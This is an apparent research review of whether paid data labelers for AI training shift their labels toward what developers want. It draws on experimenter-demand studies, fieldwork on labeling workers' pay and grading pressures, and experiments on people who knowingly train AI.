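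Participants changed their answers much more when the researchers asked for a favour. With the strong version, which began "You will do us a favor if you", the gap rose to an average of about 0.6 standard deviations, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06. Participants were about equally likely to identify the result the researchers wanted under both versions, so the favour probably made them more willing to act on what they believed. It may also have made them more certain of that belief, which a question with only two possible answers would not show.

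In another experiment, people did the same task twice, first without any cue and then with a strong request. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't move and 5% moved in the opposite direction. In the key-pressing task, de Quidt and colleagues estimated that wanting to please the researcher motivated people as much as a 20% rise in a small performance payment.

In a sample chosen to represent the US population, about 65% of people failed an attention check, and those who passed responded more to the cues than those who failed, so inattention doesn't explain these results. This is what one would expect if people have to notice a cue before it can affect their answers, and it is another reason to distinguish guessing what researchers want from low effort. Women responded more than men to strong requests, by about 0.15 standard deviations. Workers on Mechanical Turk, who need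 good approval ratings to get jobs, responded about as much as the representative sample.

Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, repeated the strong request with different tasks and found much smaller effects. They tested 236 students, 756 Mechanical Turk workers and 732 people on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. In the two online groups, each request shifted answers by 0.08 to 0.15 standard deviations compared with no request. Answers under opposite requests therefore differed by just over 0.2 standard deviations, about a third of the difference de Quidt and colleagues had found. Winichakul and colleagues suggest that the worker pool, the design or better quality checks may explain the smaller effects.

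The researchers also tried to produce false findings by pushing two groups in opposite directions. Normally, a food bank receives more when a sponsor matches each donation. The researchers asked students with matched donations to give less and students without matching to give more. The food bank still received $6.20 more per student with matching, compared with $7.65 more when the researchers made no request. These opposing requests never reversed or hid a real difference in any of the three samples. They did create a false difference online in a comparison where the true difference was close to zero, because the online samples were large enough to detect a small shift.

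Political surveys also seem to be resistant. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) describe how Mummolo and Peterson repeated five well-known political science survey experiments and told randomly chosen participants the hypothesis. Neither subtle nor explicit cues changed the results. In a hiring exercise, for instance, the researchers told some people that they expected applicants with white-sounding names to do better, and others that they expected the reverse.

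Woodley and colleagues then ran three experiments on Prolific, with 2,252 people in total. In one, participants divided a dollar with a stranger. In another, they imagined being a vet who infects animals for medical research and decided whether they would quit. In the third, they rated how warmly they felt towards people who shared their politics, before and after seeing images flashed too briefly to have much effect. Each experiment gave two groups cues in opposite directions and included a comparison group. The comparison group received no cue in the first two experiments, and in the third was told that the images would not affect their attitudes.

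| Measure | Cue towards more | Comparison group | Cue towards less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the researchers expected a large gift | 57% | 14% | 7% |
| Average gift out of $1 | 35 cents | 32 cents | 31 cents |
| Believed the researchers expected people to quit | 85% | 61% | 32% |
| Chose to quit | 58% | 55% | 53% |
| Believed the researchers expected more warmth | 60% | 31% | 25% |
| Average change in warmth, on a 100-point scale | +0.04 | +0.14 | −0.19 |

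The cues clearly changed what people thought the researchers expected, but none of the changes in behaviour was statistically significant. Combining the three experiments, Woodley and colleagues concluded that a demand effect above 0.2 standard deviations was unlikely in tasks like these. The evidence is weaker for any single task. In the experiment with the dollar, gifts rose by an estimated 0.13 standard deviations in response to the cue to give more, about half of what de Quidt and colleagues found for the same cue. The margin of error ran from slightly below zero to 0.31, so the result is consistent with either no effect or a modest one.

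In *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, Coles and colleagues combined 252 effects from 52 studies that deliberately varied what participants believed about the hypothesis. On average, answers moved towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). Most of the studies tested students in person, and effects were smaller online.

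The average effect is a poor predictor of the effect in any particular study. Coles and colleagues estimate that a new effect would probably fall between −0.46 and 0.89, which ranges from a moderate shift away from the hypothesis to a large shift towards it. They report a standard deviation of 0.28 between studies and 0.18 within them, or about 0.33 combined. If the true effects follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter of them point away from the hypothesis and nearly a fifth are larger than 0.5.

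*The effects of demand characteristics on research participant behaviours in non-laboratory settings*, a systematic review, found some signs that demand characteristics affect behaviour outside laboratories, but the studies it reviewed were few and of poor quality.

### Why the average is small and the spread is wide

The average is small partly because participants often guess what the researcher wants before being told anything. In the experiment with the dollar, 86% of people given no cue already thought the researchers expected a small gift. Telling people this could therefore change few minds, and the one-cent difference it made is almost no evidence of how much the original guess mattered. Comparing opposite cues gives a better idea of the possible effect, provided they are stronger than the cues already in the task.

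Effects also vary with what people give up by complying. In de Quidt and colleagues' key-pressing task, strong requests changed effort about 3.5 times as much when people earned nothing for pressing keys as when they were paid for performance. This fits the model, since pay gives people another reason to choose a particular level of effort. But in the other tasks, people dividing or investing real money responded about as much as people making the same choices hypothetically. Labelers usually lose no money by choosing the answer they like less. Under the model, they might therefore move further than people who must give up their own money, though the mixed results make this a weak prediction.

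Some participants resist giving the answers they think researchers want. Psychologists call this reactance, and it can cancel out other participants' compliance when answers are averaged. Seetahul and Greitemeyer, cited by Woodley and colleagues, found that regular players of violent video games understated their aggression when they believed that researchers wanted to link it to gaming. These players had a personal stake in the result. Labelers might react similarly to a company policy on religion or politics that they dislike.

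But reactance probably doesn't hide a large demand effect in ordinary tasks. Only 5% of people defied the direct request from de Quidt and colleagues. Woodley and colleagues checked whether their experiment on political warmth contained a hidden mixture of people who complied and people who resisted. Changes in warmth varied more among people they had told to expect less warmth, as such a mixture would produce, but in further analysis they found no separate groups moving in opposite directions.

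### How serious is the problem?

Many economists who have studied demand effects are not very worried about them. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence and conclude that demand effects have limited potential impact and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. Vesterlund (2018), in *Experimenter Demand Effects*, knew of no case in which a demand effect had changed a study's qualitative conclusion. Winichakul and colleagues could not reverse any real difference even by asking for favours in opposite directions, which strongly supports this view. The assumption that labelers mostly report what the company wants to hear goes well beyond what research on participants has found.

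The economists' confidence depends partly on precautions that are less common in labeling. Winichakul and colleagues note that most published economic experiments hide the hypothesis and have people decide anonymously for real money. A developer can hardly hide that it wants a helpful and harmless chatbot, and it usually needs to know which labeler produced which label. Orne also thought that people care more about a study's outcome the more time and effort they give it, and labelers may spend months on a project. These differences don't settle whether paid labelers change their answers more than research participants do, because the two groups also have different reasons for guessing what is wanted.

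A more basic difference is that economists usually compare two groups. As de Quidt and colleagues point out, if a demand effect raises both groups' answers equally, it disappears when the researcher subtracts one from the other. A developer who asks labelers to compare two answers about ibuprofen has no second group to subtract and uses the percentage choosing each answer as the result.

An effect that psychologists call small can noticeably change that percentage. A standard conversion, which Woodley and colleagues used for their vet experiment, treats one standard deviation as a change of about 1.81 in the log odds, which is the Bradley–Terry reward gap. If labelers shifted by the meta-analytic average of 0.21 standard deviations, the gap would change by 0.38, enough to turn an even split into 59–41. A shift of 0.6 would turn an even split into 75–25. The earlier example, in which ten guesses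 changed a 60–40 split into 70–30, corresponds to 0.24 standard deviations, slightly more than the average. The average shift matters much less when labelers mostly agree, because it would turn a 95–5 split into only about 97–3.

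## Why would paid labelers guess?

A labeler may judge hundreds of similar items a week for the same developer, and reviewers or software grade the results. If the grader marks a label wrong, the labeler can lose the payment for that item, get a lower approval rating, or be shut out of future work. The corrections also teach labelers what the developer wants, so their guesses can improve over time. Participants in online experiments usually don't get this chance to learn, because they take part only once and never hear whether their answers were right.

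### What it costs to disagree with the reviewer

Suppose a labeler earns $0.20 for marking a joke as "harmful" or "acceptable". They think it is acceptable, but they are 80% sure that the reviewer wants "harmful". If the reviewer checks the label and disagrees, the labeler loses the $0.20, and the drop in their accuracy score costs them another $0.30 in expected future work.

If the reviewer checks every item, answering "acceptable" has an 80% chance of losing the labeler $0.50, for an expected loss of $0.40. Answering "harmful" has a 20% chance of losing the same amount, for an expected loss of $0.10. A labeler who judges the item acceptable expects to lose $0.30 more by saying so, which is more than the item pays.

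More generally, let $p$ be the probability that the reviewer wants "harmful", $L$ the loss from a failed check, and $c$ the share of items that the reviewer checks. The extra cost of answering "acceptable" is

$$c\,(2p-1)\,L$$

If the reviewer checks only one item in ten, the expected cost of disagreeing falls from $0.30 to $0.03. Many people would give up three cents to say what they think, though fewer might do so on every disputed item for months. Labelers also may not know how often reviewers check, since gold items look like ordinary ones, so a nervous labeler may act as if every item is checked.

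Feedback matters because it changes $p$. A labeler who has no idea what the reviewer wants puts $p$ at 0.5, so the formula gives zero and the labeler has no financial reason to guess. After several corrections in the same direction, they might put $p$ at 0.95. If every item is checked, reporting their own judgment would then cost them $0.45.

These amounts are invented, but researchers who have interviewed labelers describe all the parts of the calculation.

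### What labelers have told researchers

In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) give one of the clearest descriptions of guessing. They spent several weeks observing two companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, that labeled images for outside clients, and drew on 24 interviews with labelers, managers and engineers who use labeled data.

In one project, the Buenos Aires team had to count and classify vehicles in video from a petrol station. The client had given several companies this same test and planned to hire the best, but it let each company choose the vehicle categories. The team wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. Nati, a quality analyst, explained how they decided: "We try to guess what the client would value the most".

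Nati stood to gain a contract for her employer, not a few cents an item. The project was also unusual because clients normally supplied the categories. Labelers in Sofia who sorted faces by sex, age and ethnicity for another project told the researchers that the answers were obvious. The petrol station project is therefore good evidence that people guess when they lack instructions, but it doesn't show that they guess all the time.

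Elisabeth, a reviewer at the same company, recalled an earlier project in which she had felt sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it. She concluded, "I had been wrong all along." The client may well have been right, but her reaction shows that corrections can change what labelers believe as well as what they report.

Miceli and Posada (2022) found much more explicit threats of losing work in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, a study of three online platforms operating in Venezuela and a labeling company in Argentina. They drew on 210 instruction documents, direct observation and 55 interviews, most of them with labelers. Some instructions warned that people who gave "low quality responses" would be "banned and not paid". One document included both this threat and the assurance "We value your individual opinion". A labeler reading both might reasonably wonder which opinions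 count as low quality.

Gonzalo, who worked for one of the Venezuelan platforms, described this problem in a task about hate speech. The instructions gave examples, but real posts were rarely so simple, and he had to interpret the context himself. He said of the developer that "if they don't consider something hateful, they will mark your work as wrong". For instance, he said the developer would not count a demand to kick Latinos out as hateful, although a Latino labeler would read it differently.

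Gonzalo's account shows that he knew his own judgment could count against him, but not how often he changed a label for that reason. In his example, the requester was more permissive than the labeler. A labeler who wanted to please the requester would have marked fewer texts as hateful, so guessing what the requester wants does not always make safety labels more cautious.

On some platforms, asking for clarification was difficult or risky. Juan, another Venezuelan worker, lost his account and his unpaid earnings even though his accuracy score was high. He never found out why, and he believed that asking in the platform's chat channel would get a worker banned. Labelers who can't ask about an unclear rule have to either follow their own reading or guess what the requester meant.

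A ban could do workers serious financial harm. The Venezuelan workers earned about $20 a week on average and said the country's minimum wage was around $1 a month. Olivia, who had diabetes and paid for her own insulin, said the platform was her only source of income. Workers had to earn between $5 and $12 before they could withdraw anything, so a banned worker could lose money they had already earned.

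Even occasional checks matter once the earlier example includes the risk of a ban. If a ban would cost the labeler ten weeks of income at $20 a week, and each failed check carries a 1% risk of a ban, the expected loss from a failed check rises by $2, from $0.50 to $2.50. If the reviewer checks one item in ten, answering "acceptable" now costs the labeler $0.15 on average instead of $0.03.

Miceli and Posada found that the platforms graded workers in three ways. They gave workers the same item twice and penalised them for changing their answer, compared answers with ones already on file, and treated the most common answer among workers as correct. The last method gives labelers a reason to predict what other labelers will say, even if they have no idea what the developer wants. Workers wrote guides in Spanish to translate the English instructions and to help one another keep their scores up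 and avoid bans.

### Full-time jobs don't remove the pressure

Many labelers have regular jobs, but this may not give them more freedom to disagree. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 labelers in India, along with 10 people who managed labeling projects and 12 who used the data. All 25 labelers had a degree or were studying for a postgraduate one, and most had worked for companies with formal hierarchies.

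At those companies, a quality analyst typically reviewed every file, a senior analyst checked a sample, and a project manager checked the work again before delivery. Rejected work went back to the labeler and did not count towards the next day's target. The target could rise once most people met it. One labeler recalled it going from 30 images to 40, then 50, then 65. A rejection therefore took time the labeler needed for new work, even when there was no fine.

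Labelers could also have their work rejected for breaking a rule nobody had told them about. One labeler said a client rejected road images because his team had not separated dry grass from gravel, which the original guideline had not asked for. He thought the distinction made no difference to a self-driving car in some of the scenes, but the company dismissed his objection as laziness. An experience like this gives labelers a reason to guess at unstated wishes on the next project.

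In *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) found similar pressures in China. Zhang worked for nine weeks as an intern at a labeling centre, and the team interviewed 16 workers. One, who had worked as both a labeler and a reviewer, said, "Accuracy means meeting clients' requirements". Managers enforced accuracy with pay deductions, suspensions and unpaid retraining.

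"Accuracy" in this sense suits Coyne's extension role, but it is a poor measure when the client says it wants labelers' opinions.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, repeats these findings in stronger terms. It concludes that the threat of non-payment forces workers in poorer countries to suppress their own views and guess what the requester wants. The review cites Miceli and Posada for this claim, so it does not independently confirm their findings.

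### Conditions for people who rate chatbots

Most of this fieldwork concerned images, social media posts and search results, and took place before ChatGPT made chatbot rating a large industry. More recent reporting covers people who rate chatbot answers, particularly for Google. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, drew attention to the journalist Varsha Bansal's investigation of the workers behind Google's AI. Thousands of them worked for GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi, rating and moderating the output of the Gemini chatbot and Google's AI search summaries.

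According to Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*, ten of these workers told the Guardian they had become disillusioned, partly because they worked in isolation. One AI writing evaluator at GlobalLogic told CWA, a North American union that campaigns for data workers, "I am treated like a robot". Futurism, summarising the Guardian's investigation, put the raters' pay at $16 to $21 an hour and described tight deadlines and quickly changing guidelines. They earned more in an hour or two than many of the Venezuelan workers earned in a week, but they too could lose their jobs.

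Changing guidelines could encourage guessing because a rater who learned last month's rule has to work out how much this month's differs. Having to judge unfamiliar subjects could also encourage it. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* describes a directive that stopped raters from skipping prompts far outside their expertise. A rater who knows nothing about drug interactions has little basis for preferring either ibuprofen answer, so they could easily choose based on a guess that Google is nervous about medical advice.

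However, poor working conditions are not evidence that raters changed their labels to please Google. A rater who feels exploited might follow the guidelines exactly, stop caring, or decide to be blunt about bad answers.

### What interviews can and cannot show

Interviews are good for learning how labelers arrived at a label. The stored data would not have shown that Nati's team was imagining the client's wishes, or that Gonzalo expected to lose marks for applying his own idea of hate speech. Instruction documents are also useful, because a written threat of a ban does not depend on anyone's memory.

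But interviews can't show how many labels change because of guessing. Gonzalo's account would sound much the same whether he had adjusted one label in a thousand or one in five. To find the number, researchers would need to know what the same labelers would have answered if nobody had graded them.

The interviewees may also be unusual. Miceli and Posada recruited Venezuelan workers through Facebook and Discord worker groups, and then through those members' contacts. People in such groups probably share more advice about requesters' standards than people who work alone. The companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia employed people from poor or refugee backgrounds, and most of Wang and colleagues' labelers labeled data for self-driving cars. Drawing a box around a pedestrian leaves less room for opinion than choosing between two medical answers, so guessing could be more common in preference labeling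 than in these studies.

Orne's warning about participants also applies to interviewees. A labeler talking to researchers who study workplace power may guess that the researchers want to hear about powerlessness. Others may hide their guessing because they think a good labeler should be objective, or may not have noticed that they guess. Interviews could therefore overstate or understate how much labelers guess.

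### Other ways that dependence can affect labels

Fear of losing work may simply make people follow the instructions more carefully. At one Venezuelan platform, trainers told new workers to "think like a machine and not like a human". A labeler who follows this advice will look up the rule and apply it, and won't need to guess if the rule covers the case. In one task about racist images, the requester had told workers not to count a type of antisemitic meme as racist. A labeler who marked such a meme "not racist" was following a written policy, even though it was a bad one.

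*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) found that better rules and better pay can also improve ordinary accuracy. So wanting to keep the job doesn't necessarily make a labeler worse at it, at least when the item has a right answer and the instructions help the labeler find it.

Pressure can instead make labelers rush. Sixth Tone describes labeling centres in inland China that use timers, correction slips and rework orders. While developing Bard, Gemini's predecessor, Google told raters in its guidelines that they did not need to do "a rigorous fact check" of some answers. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, raters in one example had to judge Bard's advice on doses of a blood pressure drug. A rater in a hurry might choose the refusal in the ibuprofen pair because it is shorter, without considering what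 Google wants.

In the payoff example, clicking at random can earn more than careful work when checks are rare. Suppose that judging an item properly takes a minute, clicking at random takes 30 seconds, and random clicks fail half of all checks. If the reviewer checks one item in ten, the expected loss is $0.025 per item, so random clicking earns $0.35 a minute, compared with at most $0.20 for careful work. If the reviewer checks every item, the expected loss is $0.25, which is more than the item pays. Frequent checks discourage random clicking, but they also raise the expected loss from disagreeing with the reviewer.

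The two habits can overlap. A labeler who assumes the company wants every text that contains swearing marked "harmful" can stop reading at the first swear word. This saves time, and the labels may also pass most of the checks.

Grading can also push labels towards the developer's view without anyone guessing. If a platform bans people whose answers often differ from the requester's, the workers who remain will tend to sincerely agree with the requester. Some workers also leave difficult tasks voluntarily. Members of the Venezuelan groups warned one another about unreliable requesters and tasks whose software marked correct answers as wrong.

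Labelers still have their own views despite this dependence. *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, another study based on interviews and observation, found that workers drew on their own perspectives on identity when collecting and labeling images. In the broader research on study participants, Woodley and colleagues found no significant effect of demand cues among online workers with high approval ratings, although nobody was grading those workers on whether they gave the expected answer. Lambert still lists it as an open question whether professional labelers follow their instructions or their own values.

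### Would better-paid experts guess less?

Labelers vary a great deal in how much they depend on the work. A study in China and Australia, described by the Australian research centre ADM+S, has so far found that insecure job markets push young people with digital skills into labeling. By contrast, the 30 labelers for *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of preferences about answers that combine text and images, worked full time in Beijing. They earned $8.56 to $10.23 an hour, more than twice the local minimum wage, for a standard five-day week. An unwelcome label has smaller and less immediate consequences for a labeler paid by the hour than for one who loses payment for the item.

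A doctor or pharmacist who labels part-time usually has another income, so the threat of a ban should matter less to them. Experts also tend to have firmer opinions in their own field. In the model from de Quidt and colleagues, firmer opinions mean a larger $k$, or more reluctance to move away from the answer they would give on their own.

But some people go along with a client because they respect its judgment. When Miceli and Posada asked salaried workers at the Argentine company what they did when instructions were unclear, most said they would accept the client's interpretation, since the client knew what it was building and how it planned to sell it. The founder of the Sofia company, who dealt with clients directly, gave Miceli and colleagues much the same reason.

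Deferring to the developer is often sensible. A pharmacist who prefers the ibuprofen explanation might still choose the refusal, reasoning that the developer has seen thousands of conversations in which users misread medical advice. But if the developer hired the pharmacist because it didn't know which answer was safer, the pharmacist has deferred to expertise the developer doesn't have.

This example is hypothetical, and the fieldwork did not compare experts with poorly paid labelers on the same items. Higher pay could even increase the pressure on some experts, because they would lose more income if their contract ended.

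## What do experiments on people who train AI show?

An experiment could measure how much labelers' guesses about what the developer wants change their labels. Researchers would tell one random group of labelers that the developer prefers cautious answers and another that it prefers direct ones, then compare how the two groups label the ibuprofen pair. A limited search found no published experiment of this kind on preference or safety labels, though one may exist. For now, researchers have to infer the effect from experiments that varied something else.

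Several experiments come close to testing whether labelers answer according to what they think the developer wants. Researchers have varied whether people know that their choices will train an AI, what they believe the AI can do, and what they see on the screen while choosing. All of these can change people's answers, but the changes can usually be explained without assuming that people are guessing what the developer wants.

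### Knowing that a choice will train an AI

The longest series of experiments uses the ultimatum game, a common tool in economics for studying fairness. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but many people reject offers they find unfair.

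Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, recruited 217 people on Prolific to respond to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half from an AI and half from other people. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted anything up to $3 as unfair. They told about half the participants, chosen at random, that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. In every round, these participants saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The control group saw neither and was not told about any training.

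The people training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers than the control group did, while both groups responded similarly to fair ones. Converting the reported test statistic gives a difference of roughly 0.36 standard deviations on unfair offers. Self-interest could explain this, because a fairer AI would later make the trainers better offers. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with 339 people and added a group whose AI would play only against others. This group accepted unfair offers about as rarely as the people who expected to face the AI they trained. Both training groups differed from the control group by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations.

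These shifts are larger than the average shift of 0.21 standard deviations in studies that varied what participants believed about the hypothesis. But rejecting an offer cost participants very little, because the researchers paid a bonus of only 5% of the earnings from one randomly chosen round. Turning down $3 cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, and less than a cent on average.

The change in behaviour can also outlast the training. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) report five experiments with the same general result. They later invited participants back and told them their choices would no longer train an AI. The people who had trained one before still rejected unfair offers more often, which the researchers interpret as a habit.

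The most natural explanation is that people wanted to teach the AI to be fair. They presumably valued fairness themselves, which makes this different from trying to please a developer. In the 2023 experiments, they would also have had little basis for guessing what a developer wanted, since the researchers didn't tell them how the AI would learn from their choices or what it would try to achieve.

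But a demand effect could produce the same result. Participants who read in every round that an AI is learning from them may infer that the researchers want them to set a good example. The picture of the webcam may also make them feel watched and want to look good. No group saw the webcam without hearing about the training, so the design can't separate these explanations. Treiman and colleagues mention demand characteristics only when explaining why participants treated AI and human proposers alike. They suggest that people taking part online may feel less obliged to respond differently to the two.

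The researchers did not ask participants about their motives. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news article from Washington University in St. Louis, Kool says participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". The experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) describes three follow-up experiments that tested whether people were calculating what would earn them the most. This time, the AI learned to respond to proposals instead of making them. Some participants knew that it would later respond to their own proposals. They had two financial reasons to accept unfair offers, since they would earn more immediately and train an AI that accepted their own stingy proposals later. They rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers conclude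 that people relied more on intuition than on deliberate calculation. This makes self-interest an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a wish to behave well in front of researchers, which could also be intuitive.

Information about training may also affect only the participants who take it in. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some people decide whether an AI could learn from their choices, and whether to read about how it would do so. Most agreed to the training but skipped the explanation, and then behaved much like people who had heard nothing about an AI. Those who read it rejected more unfair offers, but because they had chosen to read it, they may have been more conscientious or fair-minded to begin with. In a second experiment, a detailed explanation had about the same effect as a brief one.

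Labelers always know that their answers may train a model, so this knowledge alone can't explain why one labeler chooses the refusal and another doesn't. But the ultimatum experiments suggest that people answer differently when they see themselves as teachers. Asked which ibuprofen answer is better, a labeler might think as a user and choose the explanation they would want to read. The same labeler might think as a teacher and choose the refusal, believing that a chatbot that talks to millions of people should send them to a doctor. Both choices reflect the labeler's own judgment, but they answer different questions, and the stored label doesn't show which question the labeler had in mind.

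In the 2023 paper, Treiman and colleagues also predict that people will adapt to whatever goal they believe the AI has. For example, participants who heard that the AI was learning to maximise its own earnings might punish unfair offers more severely. An experiment that varied the stated goal would show whether people change their answers to suit or resist what they think the training is for.

### Doubts about what the model can do

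A labeler may choose the refusal because they don't trust the chatbot. Even if this explanation is correct, they may worry that a model trained to give such explanations will get another drug interaction wrong.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this kind of reasoning with a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The short road is better if the car can follow it perfectly. If the car is likely to make small mistakes, a labeler should prefer the long road, even when the recorded drive along the cliff went well.

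To test whether people think this way, the researchers showed participants pairs of simulated driving videos and asked which they preferred. Both cars in each pair drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. Before choosing, one randomly assigned group watched a video of the car obeying traffic laws and overtaking safely. Another group watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. The researchers told everyone that their preferences would help improve the car.

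People who had watched the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had watched the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect size (Cliff's delta) was 0.31. In random pairs with one person from each group, the crash viewer would have the stronger preference for caution 31 percentage points more often than the safe-drive viewer would. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video, so it is unclear which video had the larger effect.

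The result is also less secure than it looks from the p-value. The researchers collected data from 259 people, but only 146 passed the quality checks. The final analysis used 46 people per group and counted only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. The videos may have changed which answers people felt confident about, in which case the groups were no longer strictly comparable.

The difference has at least three possible explanations. The crash may have convinced people that the car was a poor driver, as Dandekar and colleagues believe. Written comments support this, since people who saw the crash described the car's abilities less favourably. Watching a crash may instead have made people more cautious about driving in general. Or participants may have inferred that researchers who open a survey with a crash want to see concern about safety, which would be a demand effect.

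Unwarranted caution in labels can make a capable model worse, whatever the reason for the caution. In a simulated grid with a cliff, the researchers trained an agent that always carried out its intended moves. It earned an average return of 7.92 when the simulated labels were based on the belief that it would never slip, but only 3.47 when they were based on the belief that it would move at random half the time. The second set of labels honestly reflected a false belief about the agent. A labeler who underestimates the chatbot could do similar damage when labeling the ibuprofen pair, without thinking about what the company wants.

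### What labelers see on the screen

Developers can also influence labels through the labeling software. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to do this so that people's choices would fit the mathematical assumptions of the algorithm that would learn from those choices.

Participants first learned a game's scoring rule, called the reward function. In one example, a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin it collects, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then watched pairs of short clips of a vehicle moving across a grid and chose the better clip in each pair. The researchers taught everyone the same rule, so any difference between the groups should come from how people used it to compare clips.

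People can compare clips in two ways. They can add up the points the vehicle earns during the clip, which the researchers call the partial return. Or they can ask how much worse the vehicle's moves were than the best ones available, which is called regret:

$$\text{partial return} = \sum_t r_t \qquad\qquad \text{regret} = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the number of points from move $t$. $V^*(s_t)$ is the highest total the vehicle can still reach from its current position, and $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the highest total it can reach if it first makes the move shown in the clip.

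Suppose a vehicle loses one point per move and gains one per coin, and two clips each show three moves. In the first, the vehicle collects two coins but wanders off course, which adds four moves to its trip. In the second, it heads straight for the destination but doesn't arrive before the clip ends. The first clip looks better by partial return (−1 compared with −3), but the second looks better by regret (0 compared with 2). The first clip's regret is 2 because the detour loses four points and gains two.

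In one experiment, researchers showed participants either the partial return or the regret next to each clip, without telling them to use these figures. The filtered data covered 39 people in the partial-return group, 43 in the regret group and 42 in a control group that saw no figures. In both groups that saw figures, participants' choices fitted the displayed measure better than the control group's did (p < 0.01 in both cases).

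Another experiment taught people to calculate one of the two measures and let them practise with feedback. The training again moved their choices towards the measure they had learned, though each group had only ten people, with 50 pairs per person. The researchers then trained people on this game and tested them on a different one about a spaceship. Only the training in partial return carried over. Regret is harder to calculate, and the researchers suspect that learning it along with a new game tired people out. Changing just the wording of the question had some effect, but only for certain measures in certain settings.

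The training experiment shows that people can learn a rule and apply it, which is what Coyne's extension role requires. The researchers told participants what they wanted, so the experiment is not evidence of guessing. The experiment with displayed figures comes closer to such evidence, because a participant who sees a number beside each clip may well conclude that the researchers want them to use it. But participants may also use the number because it saves them from doing the arithmetic. To separate the two explanations, researchers could display a number with no bearing on which clip is better and see whether people still follow it.

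Participants also had little reason to resist the cue, since few people have strong feelings about an imaginary delivery vehicle, whereas many have views on whether a chatbot should discuss medicines. In de Quidt and colleagues' model, the grid game has a small $k$, so even a weak cue could have a large effect. The results don't show that a similar cue would lead a labeler to give up a firm opinion.

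Training people to make choices that fitted a measure better didn't always improve what the algorithm learned. When people were trained to use regret, the reward functions learned from their choices led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from the control group's choices. Training people to use partial return gave comparatively poor results, even though their choices fitted that measure better.

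Labels can also change because of details unrelated to what anyone wants. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) asked people whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language, as two separate questions. When both questions appeared on one screen, people found hate speech in 41.3% of tweets and offensive language in 40.0%. Splitting the task across two screens changed the results significantly. The layout may have affected how much effort people made, or whether they treated the two questions as alternatives. A change in labels after a change in the software therefore does not by itself show that labelers guessed what the developer wanted.

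In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), researchers prompted 60 people to draw on their lived experience when labeling texts, and compared them with 44 people who received no prompt. The average harm rating was 3.12 with the prompt and 2.78 without it (p = 0.029). This difference is hard to interpret because the prompt may have helped people recognise harm they would otherwise have missed, but it may also have suggested that the researchers were looking for harm.

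The breakdown of the results slightly supports the second explanation. Harm ratings rose by 0.40 among people without relevant lived experience and by 0.28 among those with it, the opposite of what one would expect if the prompt worked by bringing back personal memories. However, this gap is small and could easily be chance. The prompt also made people's labels for each item more varied, whereas a shared guess would often make them more alike.

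### When labelers have no settled opinion

Labelers can replace their own judgment with a guess about what the developer wants only if they have a judgment in the first place. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for evidence of this in two existing datasets: PRISM, in which people scored chatbots' replies, and PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers found cases in which the same person had rated two very similar items, and counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms.

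In 44 of the inconsistent cases from PRISM, the person had rated exactly the same reply to the same prompt. The researchers sorted these cases into four types:

| Type of response | What it reflects | Example of conflicting ratings | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real opinion, but the task requires an answer | A routine greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
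| Measurement artifact | Confusion, inattention or misuse of the scale | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real opinion, though it may not be fully settled | A reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection: 63 and 85 | 1 |

The researchers classified only ratings that had already turned out to be inconsistent, so most people with firm opinions would not appear in the table. The table therefore doesn't show that only one label in 44 is genuine. The types also depend on the researchers' view of what someone could reasonably have an opinion about. For example, they treated the greeting as a non-attitude because they saw no plausible reason to score it differently on different days.

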